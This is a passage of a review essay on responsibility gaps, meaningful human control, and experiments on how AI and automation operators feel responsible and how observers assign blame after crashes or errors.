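Elish's argument implies that blame often has a better target than the operator. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes there may be no proper target. People usually hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that neither can in principle predict how a machine that learns will behave, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Society could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

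The argument depends on the principle that people are to blame only for what they could control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates this with a driver who has her car checked regularly and drives carefully, but loses a wheel. She is not to blame for the damage if nobody could have foreseen the wheel coming off. Blaming the machine does not help much either, since a learning program has no intentions or understanding of right and wrong in the ordinary sense.

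Critics reply that designers and employers fill the gap. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises Sven Nyholm's view that using an automated car is a collaboration in which people set the goals and supervise the machine, and are therefore responsible for it. One can add that a company need not predict a particular mistake to be responsible for it. A firm that releases a coding agent may not know whose files the agent will delete, but it can foresee that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones. The firm can limit the permission, test the agent or warn the user.

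This reply applies to most of the accidents that automation researchers have studied. The sensor fault at the dairy happened every month. Uber's engineers had written software that could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and Ford had designed its cruise control to ignore certain stationary cars at high speed. None of these limits was unpredictable in Matthias's sense.

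The reply is weaker when many people each made a small and reasonable contribution. One engineer may have chosen the training data, another the tests, and a manager the release date. *Find the Gap* discusses this problem of "many hands", in which modern organisations spread decisions so widely that few people can answer for the result. The problem comes from how the company divides its work, and it would arise even if the machine did not learn. The company can reduce it by giving one person the authority to stop a release.

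If a harm occurs even though everyone took sensible precautions, nobody may deserve blame, just as nobody does when the wheel comes off a well-maintained car. It is debatable whether this is a new kind of responsibility gap or ordinary bad luck with a new kind of machine. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several philosophers who deny or challenge that such gaps exist, including Christian List, who thinks that an AI system might itself bear responsibility, as an organisation can. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* instead defends some gaps as desirable.

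### Meaningful human control

Matthias described a problem that might arise once a machine is in use, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how people could design systems to prevent it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many governments wanted people to remain in control but nobody had defined what this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

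The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One example of a failure is a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classed a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system can therefore give the right answers for a long time without tracking what its users care about.

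A machine can meet the tracking condition without anyone operating it from moment to moment. If an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists, engineers can improve the car, or planners can give it a separate lane without cyclists. Meeting the condition does not guarantee good behaviour. A weapon that carries out a commander's unlawful attack exactly as intended is under meaningful human control, and the commander is to blame.

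The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this a responsibility gap. Training the commanders to understand the weapon's limits would close it.

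On this account, an organisation has to prepare for responsibility in advance by matching knowledge with authority. The account does not assign the operator a percentage share. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, makes the related point that a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person. The driver also needs suitable training and a system that allows them to act.

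Kozlovski's main objection is that moral reasons do not always favour one action. Two job applicants may have such different strengths that neither is better overall, so a program that recommends one of them cannot be tracking a reason that settles the matter. A defender could say that the program tracks people's reasons well enough if it picks any option those reasons allow. But someone may still have to explain the decision to the rejected applicant, and saying that the program made it would explain little.

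The conditions are also hard to measure. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people drove a simulated car that partly steered itself. On each automated drive, the car headed towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood their intentions when they and the automation were turning the wheel against each other. This is a sensible first step, but a driver may feel understood by a car that is tracking the wrong thing, as users of the wolf program might have until it mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf.

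### Accepting an impossible role

Tracing can also link responsibility to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. In earlier work, van den Hoven applied similar reasoning to pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance. Before the flight, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, whether the system will allow the right action in an emergency. A pilot who could have done this but did not may be responsible for a later collision, even if the pilot could no longer prevent it.

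This would be harsh if applied to every operator. Someone who takes a job with two seconds to check each of a machine's decisions can see that the time is short, but may not know how often the machine is wrong or what its mistakes look like. The operator may also need the wages, and someone else would probably take the job if they refused. Douer and Meyer describe a similar problem, the "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an organisation gives a person a duty without the power to carry it out.

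Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this objection by giving designers a matching duty. Pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so the people who build a system must let its users find out whether they can do what the role demands. If the operator made a proper check and the fault lay elsewhere, responsibility passes to the people who caused the fault. This does not solve the problem of wages, because an operator can know that a role is impossible and still have no realistic way to decline it.

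A person can be responsible for accepting an impossible role, but only if they could have discovered the problem and had a reasonable alternative. In that case they are responsible for taking the risk, but the employer who created the role usually knew more and had more freedom to change it. Accepting the role does not excuse everything the person does afterwards. No one could have expected the Tempe operator to watch an uneventful road for hours without her attention drifting, but she could have chosen not to watch a television programme.

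The BlueCruise drivers had more freedom to refuse, since nobody was paying them to use the system. But the owner's manual did not specify when the cruise control would ignore a stationary car. Even a driver who read the whole manual would not have learned about that limit, and Ford is responsible for leaving it out.

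## Experiments on how responsible operators feel

How responsible supervisors feel may not match their duties or their causal responsibility. A pilot who feels like a passenger may be less inclined to check the autopilot. An operator who feels guilty about an accident may accept blame for it even if nobody could have prevented it.

Psychologists often study how responsible operators feel through the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event through one's own action. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes this feeling from the judgement people make afterwards about whether they caused something. Researchers can ask people to report the judgement on a rating scale, but the feeling is harder to measure because people seldom notice it until an action goes wrong.

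### Intentional binding

In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported a possible indirect measure of the feeling of agency. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the gap to be shorter than it is, or longer than it is if the movement was involuntary. Haggard called the shortening intentional binding, and many researchers have since treated a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

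Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied the measure to people supervising automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route. On every trial, another aircraft appeared in its path. The computer always detected the conflict, but its share of the remaining work varied.

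| Condition | Choosing a new heading | Dialling it in | Pressing the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then said whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated the delay. After every nine trials they also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

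With each increase in automation, people judged the delay to be longer and their own part smaller. The first three conditions all ended with the same button press, so the press cannot explain the differences between them. Choosing the heading and dialling it in seem to have mattered too. The fourth condition is harder to interpret because participants did not press anything, and binding is supposed to depend on an action. The effect was absent at the shortest delay.

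Berberian and colleagues found that each person's time estimates and ratings were strongly correlated across the four conditions (−0.84 on average), and took this as support for binding as a measure of agency. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each uses only four points and any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. Boredom would probably have correlated strongly with the time estimates too. The time estimates may also have changed because people who have just worked out a heading have more on their minds and pay less attention to time.

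Help from a computer can make people feel more in control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes an experiment in which people doing a pointing task had a stronger sense of agency when a computer ignored their wrong commands than when it obeyed every command. Ueda and colleagues suggest that low and medium levels of assistance strengthen the sense of agency because people perform better and credit themselves with the success. Above about 90 percent automation, people can no longer credit themselves, and their sense of agency weakens even though performance continues to improve.

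### What does binding measure?

Some researchers doubt that intentional binding has much to do with intention. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki and colleagues had people in virtual reality press a button, watch a virtual hand press it, or see the button move by itself. Binding was just as strong when people watched the hand as when they pressed the button, although they reported more agency when they pressed it. The researchers concluded that binding comes from seeing one event cause another.

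Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) could not reproduce this in *Intentional binding*. They suspected that mixing short and long delays had pulled everyone's estimates towards the middle and hidden a real difference, so they presented each delay in a separate block. Their 26 participants estimated the delay at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, 335 when they watched the hand and 308 when the button moved alone. But when Wiesing and Zimmermann went back to mixing the delays, they still found stronger binding for people's own presses. The order of the delays therefore does not explain why the two teams disagree.

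*No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) reported that people gave no shorter estimates after moving voluntarily than after something else moved them. The measure also looks unreliable for individuals. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, reports that 15 of 35 people in one set of data and 11 of 20 in another showed the opposite of the expected effect on at least one of its two components. Random error could explain some of these reversals, but the test would still be a poor way to tell whether a particular pilot feels in control.

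Berberian's main result depends only partly on how this dispute is resolved, because participants' ratings of how much they had caused also fell. Those ratings are easier to trust but less surprising, since the participants had done less.

### Giving instructions to a computer

Someone who uses an AI agent may give one instruction and leave the rest to the machine. Didion and colleagues studied a simple version of this in two experiments. In the first, participants pressed a key, the computer then spoke a command in a synthetic voice, and the command led to an outcome. The second used a game to make the outcome more meaningful, and also asked participants whether they had caused it.

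People showed binding for the computer's first response but not for the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. In an earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues, in which one person led and another followed, the leader similarly showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed binding for its effect.

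A user whose coding agent deletes the wrong files might therefore not feel that they deleted them, yet accept on reflection that their instruction caused the deletion. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage such reflection. This is reasonable if the aim is for people to acknowledge their part, but it is a separate question whether reflection would lead them to give better instructions or check the results.

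### A good alarm and a poor one

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model calculates a person's causal share, which lets researchers compare how much people contribute with how much they think they contribute. In Douer and Meyer's first experiments, which had no observers, the share that the model predicted for a task also predicted how responsible people felt. About half of this effect seemed to come from how people had actually behaved. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) added an observer.

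Sixty engineering students worked in 30 pairs on a simulated quality check. In each pair, an "actor" judged whether items were defective from the height of a rectangle, while an "observer" sat behind and saw everything the actor saw. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. An alarm also classified each item. The pairs did 100 trials with an accurate alarm, which was right 87 percent of the time, and 100 with a poor one, which was right 69 percent of the time and could tell defective items from good ones no better than the actor could.

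| | Accurate alarm | Poor alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's causal share if the actor used the alarm in the best way | 12% | 69% |
| Actor's causal share from the choices actually made | 49% | 81% |
| Actor's contribution as actors rated it (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Actor's contribution as observers rated it (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Both groups recognised that the actor contributed less when the alarm was accurate. Converted linearly to a scale of 0 to 100 percent, the actors' ratings come to about 25 and 58 percent. Both are below the shares calculated from their choices, so the actors may have interfered more than they realised. The conversion is crude, though, because people rated their agreement with statements rather than estimating percentages.

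Actors with the accurate alarm did worse by interfering. They classified about 81 percent of items correctly, as calculated from the average response rates, but would have got 87 percent right if they had always obeyed the alarm.

Observers' ratings of the actor's contribution differed by 1.1 points between the two alarms, while actors' own ratings differed by 2.0. Douer and Meyer suggest that a manager watching from further away might be even less sensitive to what the machine contributes, and might hold operators responsible even when they had been right to trust it, as the managers at the Israeli dairy had seemed to do. But observers rated the actor's contribution higher than actors did only with the accurate alarm. They rated it slightly lower with the poor one, and their ratings were not higher overall.

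The questions also limit what we can conclude about responsibility from the experiment. They were about how much the actor had used, relied on and needed the alarm, and none of them used the word "responsible". A person could agree that the alarm did most of the task and still feel responsible for every mistake.

The actors did show some bias in their own favour. They rated their own ability to tell good items from bad above the poor alarm's, although the experimenters had made the two equal. They seem to have treated the alarm's errors as a sign of poor quality but made more allowance for their own.

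### Choosing among six actions, or only one

An alarm leaves the final choice to the operator, but some systems also restrict the options. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten flight videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

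Some participants could choose any of the six actions. For others, a simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The system never removed the correct action, but on the tenth flight every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

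| Measure | People with one action, compared with the others | People with two, four or six actions, compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | Lower | No significant difference |
| Correct decisions on the first nine flights | More | No significant difference |
| Time taken to decide | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Developer's responsibility | No significant difference | No significant difference |

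People with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. According to the paper's summary, judgements of the AI system did not change either, but the results include a significant difference in these judgements between people with one action and people with six.

A company may require human oversight partly to make decisions safer and partly so that a person takes responsibility for them. In this experiment, those goals conflicted. The only restriction that improved decisions, which left people one action, was also the only one that weakened their feeling of responsibility. Leaving them two actions preserved that feeling but did not make the drone significantly safer.

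The safety half of this conflict partly reflects how Faas and colleagues built the task. When participants could select only one action, that action was always correct on the first nine flights, so they could go wrong there only by rejecting it or running out of time. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six. The system removed the least suitable actions first, so participants with six had probably ruled those out themselves. A system that removed the most tempting mistake and left several acceptable actions might improve safety without taking away the choice.

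A bigger problem is that the final flight does not fit Faas and colleagues' conclusion that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. Every action on that flight ended in a crash, yet people with two or more actions felt more responsible than people with fewer, though all were equally unable to prevent it. The appearance of a choice seems to be what matters. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer "pseudo-choices", and their results suggest that these could make operators feel more responsible. Such an operator would be an especially convenient moral crumple zone, because they might feel guilty about a crash that no available action could have prevented.

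The difference in felt responsibility has another possible explanation. People with several actions made more mistakes on the first nine flights, so they had probably crashed the drone before the last one. When they rated their responsibility for "the crash", some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that a better choice would have avoided. People with one action had few such mistakes to remember.

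The participants presumably had little experience of flying drones, and nothing real was at stake. A professional whose choices are restricted by an AI system might feel less responsible, or might resent the restriction and still feel responsible. Faas and colleagues call their measure moral responsibility, but it was a single statement that participants could also have read as being about causal responsibility.

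With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small differences between two, four and six actions. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which the sense of agency rose step by step with the number of alternatives. Perhaps the sense of agency increases gradually, while people accept responsibility for a bad outcome as soon as they have any choice.

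Sharing a decision with a machine does not by itself seem to reduce felt responsibility more than sharing it with a person. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), people played a game in which two parties jointly decided how to divide money. Participants felt about as responsible and as guilty with a machine partner as with a human one.

### Drivers who felt in control

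George and colleagues, whose simulated car steered towards a motorcyclist on each automated drive, also compared what drivers felt with what they did. The experiment used two kinds of automated steering. In one, the driver and the car turned the wheel together, each sensing the other's force. In the other, the car gave up the steering when the driver pushed hard enough, then took it back after the driver let go.

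Drivers reacted faster when they and the car steered together. After each drive, they rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control and felt responsible for the driving. Drivers who felt more in control reacted more slowly, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected.

Complacency is one possible reason, but it doesn't easily explain why the joint steering seemed to give drivers a greater feeling of control as well as faster reactions. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which the driver notices more. If so, a driver could feel most in control after nearly hitting someone.

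The result may also be due to chance. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour. One was significant in the predicted direction, this one was significant in the opposite direction, and the other 13 were not significant. With so many tests, a p-value of .014 is weak evidence.

Contrary to two of the predictions, drivers did not feel significantly more responsible when they took over more often or departed further from the car's planned path. They rated their responsibility fairly high with both kinds of steering, perhaps because they had been instructed to intervene if the car behaved unsafely. In written comments, some said they had felt less responsible on monotonous stretches, and one said they had felt more responsible because the system was new and hard to trust.

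### Do people who feel less responsible watch less closely?

*Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI-based hiring, describes diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task unconsciously leave part of their responsibility to others, including machines. They may then check the machine's advice less. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) mentions a proposal that operators who are out of the loop perform poorly partly because they lose their sense of agency.

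The most direct support comes from Skitka, who found a link between off-loading responsibility to a monitoring aid and making errors, although the students in her study reported the off-loading only afterwards.

Other results do not fit the idea well. Douer and Meyer's actors recognised that they contributed little when the alarm was accurate, yet they overruled it too often. But 40 percent of the items were defective, so the actors always had something to do. Douer and Meyer expect people to rely more on the alarm when defects are rare, as they are in most real monitoring jobs.

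Faas's results do not suggest that participants who were given only one action approved it without thinking. They decided faster than the other groups, but they also had less to compare. They rejected the only available action 22 times, while each of the other groups rejected all its actions between 6 and 11 times. These numbers are small, though, and rejecting an action did not help the drone. The experiment was also a poor test of monitoring, because a sound alerted participants to every problem and they had to explain each decision.

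A better test would vary how responsible people feel, keep the machine, the workload and the available actions the same, and record how often people check for failures. Without such a comparison, the attentional account of complacency can explain most of the same behaviour, whether or not people feel responsible.

Companies may find it much easier to make supervisors feel responsible for a machine than to make them good at catching its mistakes. If a weak feeling of responsibility caused poor monitoring, reminding people of their duty should help considerably. But Skitka's students made about as many errors when she told them that they must verify the aid's advice, and some of Victor's drivers hit an obstacle despite explicit instructions to supervise the car.

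## Experiments on whom observers blame

A supervisor who feels little responsibility for a crash may still get most of the blame for it. Researchers mostly use vignette experiments to study how observers assign blame. Participants read versions of a short story and judge what happened. If the versions differ in only one detail, such as whether a human or a machine was driving, that detail must explain any systematic difference in the judgements.

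### One mistake or two

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who monitors and can override the first. Either driver can be a human or a machine. A machine that drives while a human monitors it resembles partial driving automation.

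In one story, the main driver kept to a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, both on a 100-point scale. They rated the drivers separately, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

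In the first experiment, when only the second driver made a mistake, participants rated that driver about 64 points higher than the other. The gap was similar whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants rated a human about 17 points higher than a machine.

The machine's rating also depended on its partner, even when the machine did the same thing. A machine that drove towards the pedestrian scored 68 if another machine was monitoring it and 57 if a human was. In the second experiment, a machine driving alone scored 76. Sharing the car with a human lowered the score to 60 if the machine was the main driver and 49 if it was the monitor. People therefore seem to excuse a machine partly because a human was there to prevent the accident.

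The gap between human and machine varied a great deal across the five experiments.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Human's rating minus machine's when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain story | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Plain story, with different cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Story presented as a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
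| 5. Same article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both drivers err, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead. The last row is the best guide to American public opinion, and it gives this prediction little support. The gap is statistically significant, but participants still rated the machine at about 66 out of 100. The fourth and fifth experiments used the same article, so their results probably differ because of who took part. The first four experiments recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

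### Drivers who had no time to act

In these stories, either driver could have saved the pedestrian. Real supervisors often have too little time to act, as the takeover studies showed. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested whether people allow for this when they assign blame. Their 238 participants read about Robyn, whose car had driven itself successfully for a long time. The car then encountered an unfamiliar situation and prompted Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

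Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn was watching the road, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn was and whether Robyn could have taken control successfully. They then rated the responsibility of Robyn, the car and the manufacturer on separate 100-point scales.

Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware and less able to take over, but held that driver more responsible than an attentive one. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points lower than that of Robyn, the driver, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. Participants who thought Robyn less able to avoid the crash did not hold Robyn significantly less responsible or shift responsibility to the manufacturer. It made no significant difference whether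 Robyn had chosen the distraction or had drifted into thought.

The participants' judgement may be more reasonable than its resemblance to Elish's moral crumple zone suggests. Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately did not specify whether they meant causal, moral, legal or role responsibility. A driver who cannot avoid a crash may still have neglected a duty to watch the road. Many participants gave this kind of explanation for their ratings, writing that by using the car, Robyn had agreed to supervise it. This is a fair criticism of a driver who reads the news for several minutes, but less fair of one whose mind wanders, because people cannot simply decide to stay alert for hours.

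Distraction is also an awkward test of whether ability matters, because it makes Robyn less able to respond, which is a reason for leniency, but also gives people something to criticise. The statistical model is meant to separate the two effects, but a cleaner experiment would keep the driver attentive and vary only the time available, for example from half a second to ten seconds.

Other evidence suggests that ability does affect blame. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) studied high-risk decisions that went wrong because an AI system misclassified something. How much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought that party had a duty to prevent the mistake and was able to.

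### The cost of having a manual mode

Robyn had to supervise the car, but Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, studied blame for people who had no such duty. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes one of their experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in the year 2035. The car was safer than a human driver, but it swerved into traffic and severely injured two people. Some participants read that the car could only drive itself, and others read that it also had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one.

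Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. Arnestad and colleagues found the same pattern with a surgical robot, an AI system that reads X-rays and a program that picks shares. According to their summary, people blame the human more even if that person lacks the time or ability to take control.

In another experiment with 454 Americans, the existence of a manual mode made people more likely to see the human as a cause of the accident and to imagine that the human could have prevented it. Both judgments were associated with more blame. This held even when the story described the AI as less likely to err than a human. In Faas's drone experiment, futile choices similarly made people feel more responsible for their own crashes.

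However, the versions of the car story differed in more than the equipment. The owner of the car with a manual mode had also decided not to use it, and participants may have blamed the owner for that decision rather than for simply having a steering wheel. Blaming the decision would be strange, because the owner had chosen the safer way to drive.

Most people seem to want a manual mode anyway. In a group of 97 Americans choosing between two otherwise identical self-driving cars, most preferred the one with a manual mode, even though it cost 10 percent more and the autonomous mode drove much better.

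People can hold an occupant responsible for an injury caused by a car even when it has no manual mode. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them controlled the vehicle, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Across seven experiments with 2,668 people, participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. Participants did not think these occupants had more control, but did expect them to foresee the possible consequences of using a driverless car. Participants may also have held the ordinary taxi passenger less responsible because they could blame the human driver.

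### When people blame the machine more

Some experiments seem to show the opposite bias. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had people judge a driver who made a mistake and crashed. Some participants read only about human drivers and others only about machines. The situations were simple, complex or novel. In a novel situation, for example, the only way past a stationary vehicle might be to cross the central line illegally.

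In the second of two experiments, with 317 people, the average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People therefore blamed less when the situation was more difficult, but they blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. This difference between machines and humans was unclear in simple situations.

The result is puzzling because participants also thought the situations were harder for machines and that machines were more likely to make a mistake in them. High expectations of machines therefore cannot explain the extra blame. In 2021, Peng Liu and colleagues also reported more blame for the machine.

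In a study of workplace robots by Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan, 164 people read about accidents that involved a human and a robot. NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, reports that participants usually blamed the human who was operating a robot, but usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. According to the researchers' own more cautious summary, printed below the press release, people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human, and blamed a robot under human control hardly more than the surroundings. The robot therefore got more blame when the human was monitoring instead of operating, but on average not more than the human did.

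Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied humans and machines that act independently, with neither supervising the other. Across three experiments, 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two experiments, people blamed whoever had violated a norm, and whether the violator was human or machine made no significant difference. In the third, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, again regardless of which was human.

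### How much of the conflict is real?

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what people were comparing.

| Who was involved | Who made a mistake | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| A human and a machine sharing a car | Only the second driver | The second driver, human or machine |
| A human and a machine sharing a car | Both | The human, by about 3 to 17 points |
| A lone human driver or a lone machine driver, judged by different people | The only driver | The machine |
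| A human and a machine acting independently | One violated a norm | The one who violated it |
| A driver with a duty to supervise, the car and its manufacturer | The car needed help and the driver failed to give it | The driver |
| The owner of a fully autonomous car and its manufacturer | The car | The manufacturer, but by less if there was a manual mode |

The experiments with lone drivers are consistent with those with shared cars. People can blame a machine more than a human when each drives alone but less when the two drive together, because they judge the machine less harshly when it has a human partner. Awad and colleagues observed this drop in blame directly.

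A supervisor's duty helps explain the last two rows. Robyn had to be ready to take over, while the owner of the 2035 car could leave the driving to the machine. But duty cannot explain everything, because Awad's participants rated humans higher than machines even though either could be the monitor. Being the monitor rather than the main driver raised some ratings and lowered others, always by less than seven points.

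Meier's result may be compatible with Awad's despite the apparent conflict. The gap in Awad's national sample was 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. With 200 people instead of 2,000, the standard error would have been about 2.7, roughly as large as the gap, so an experiment with a few hundred people could easily have missed it. The 17-point gap in Awad's first two experiments is harder to reconcile with Meier's result, unless it matters that one driver had the job of correcting the other.

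### Ratings that have to add up

How researchers ask about blame can also affect the answer. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* used stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first experiment, 180 people divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

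In the second experiment, Joo made an AI seem more human by describing it as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. This time, people rated each party's blame separately from 1 to 7. The human-like description increased blame for the AI but did not significantly reduce blame for anyone else. In the third experiment, people again divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties, and the company again got a smaller share if the AI seemed human, although the evidence was weak (p = .045, one-tailed). Joo did not isolate the effect of the rating method, because the stories and participants also changed between experiments. Even so, people can blame a machine without excusing the company, and ratings that must add up to 100 percent can hide this.

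*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its 1,801 participants read about two-member bank teams that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants. The stories did not say which member was at fault. Participants moved a slider between the two members, where 100 meant that the human employee in question was fully responsible.

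People assigned the employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI system than when it was a colleague. In one experiment, people judging a serious error made by others gave the employee an average score of about 65 with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. In another, people who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one, so they still assigned the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

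Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that working with an AI system increases the responsibility people assign to the human. But a slider records only how responsibility is split between the employee and the partner, so the employee's score would also rise if people assigned less to the partner. Suppose someone thinks that two human colleagues each deserve 60 points of blame, which puts the slider at 50. If that person still gave the employee 60 points but gave an AI partner only 30, the employee's score would rise to 60 / (60 + 30), or about 67.

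People's judgments also varied widely around the averages. When people judged themselves in the first experiment, the standard deviation was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a human one. Different beliefs about machines may explain some of this variation. In a small study of 48 people, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that those who believed more strongly in perfect automation put less blame on a human analyst and more on the AI system.

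### Radiologists who missed what an AI found

In most of these stories the machine had failed, but a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues included cases in which the machine was right and the human was wrong. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. One version of each case did not mention AI, and four gave different information about an AI system that had examined the same images.

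AZmed, which sells AI systems for radiology, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9 percent of participants judged against a radiologist who missed an abnormality the AI had flagged. Participants were less likely to find the radiologist at fault if the AI had also missed it, but a summary by the podcast Code & Cure suggests that this gave the radiologist little protection. An AI that found the abnormality could therefore hurt the radiologist's case more than one that missed it would help.

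A juror can reasonably treat the AI's flag as evidence that the abnormality was visible, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. If only one flag in ten is correct, a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, but a lawsuit will concern one of the cases in which the radiologist was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling participants the AI's error rates made them judge the radiologist less severely. A court could easily use this remedy for hindsight bias.

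How the radiologist works also affects blame. In the experiment described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a preprint of a follow-up study, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice rather than once. The radiologist missed the bleed either way, so participants seem to have given credit for visible care. A hospital might adopt double reading just to reduce liability, although the experiment did not test whether it catches more bleeds.

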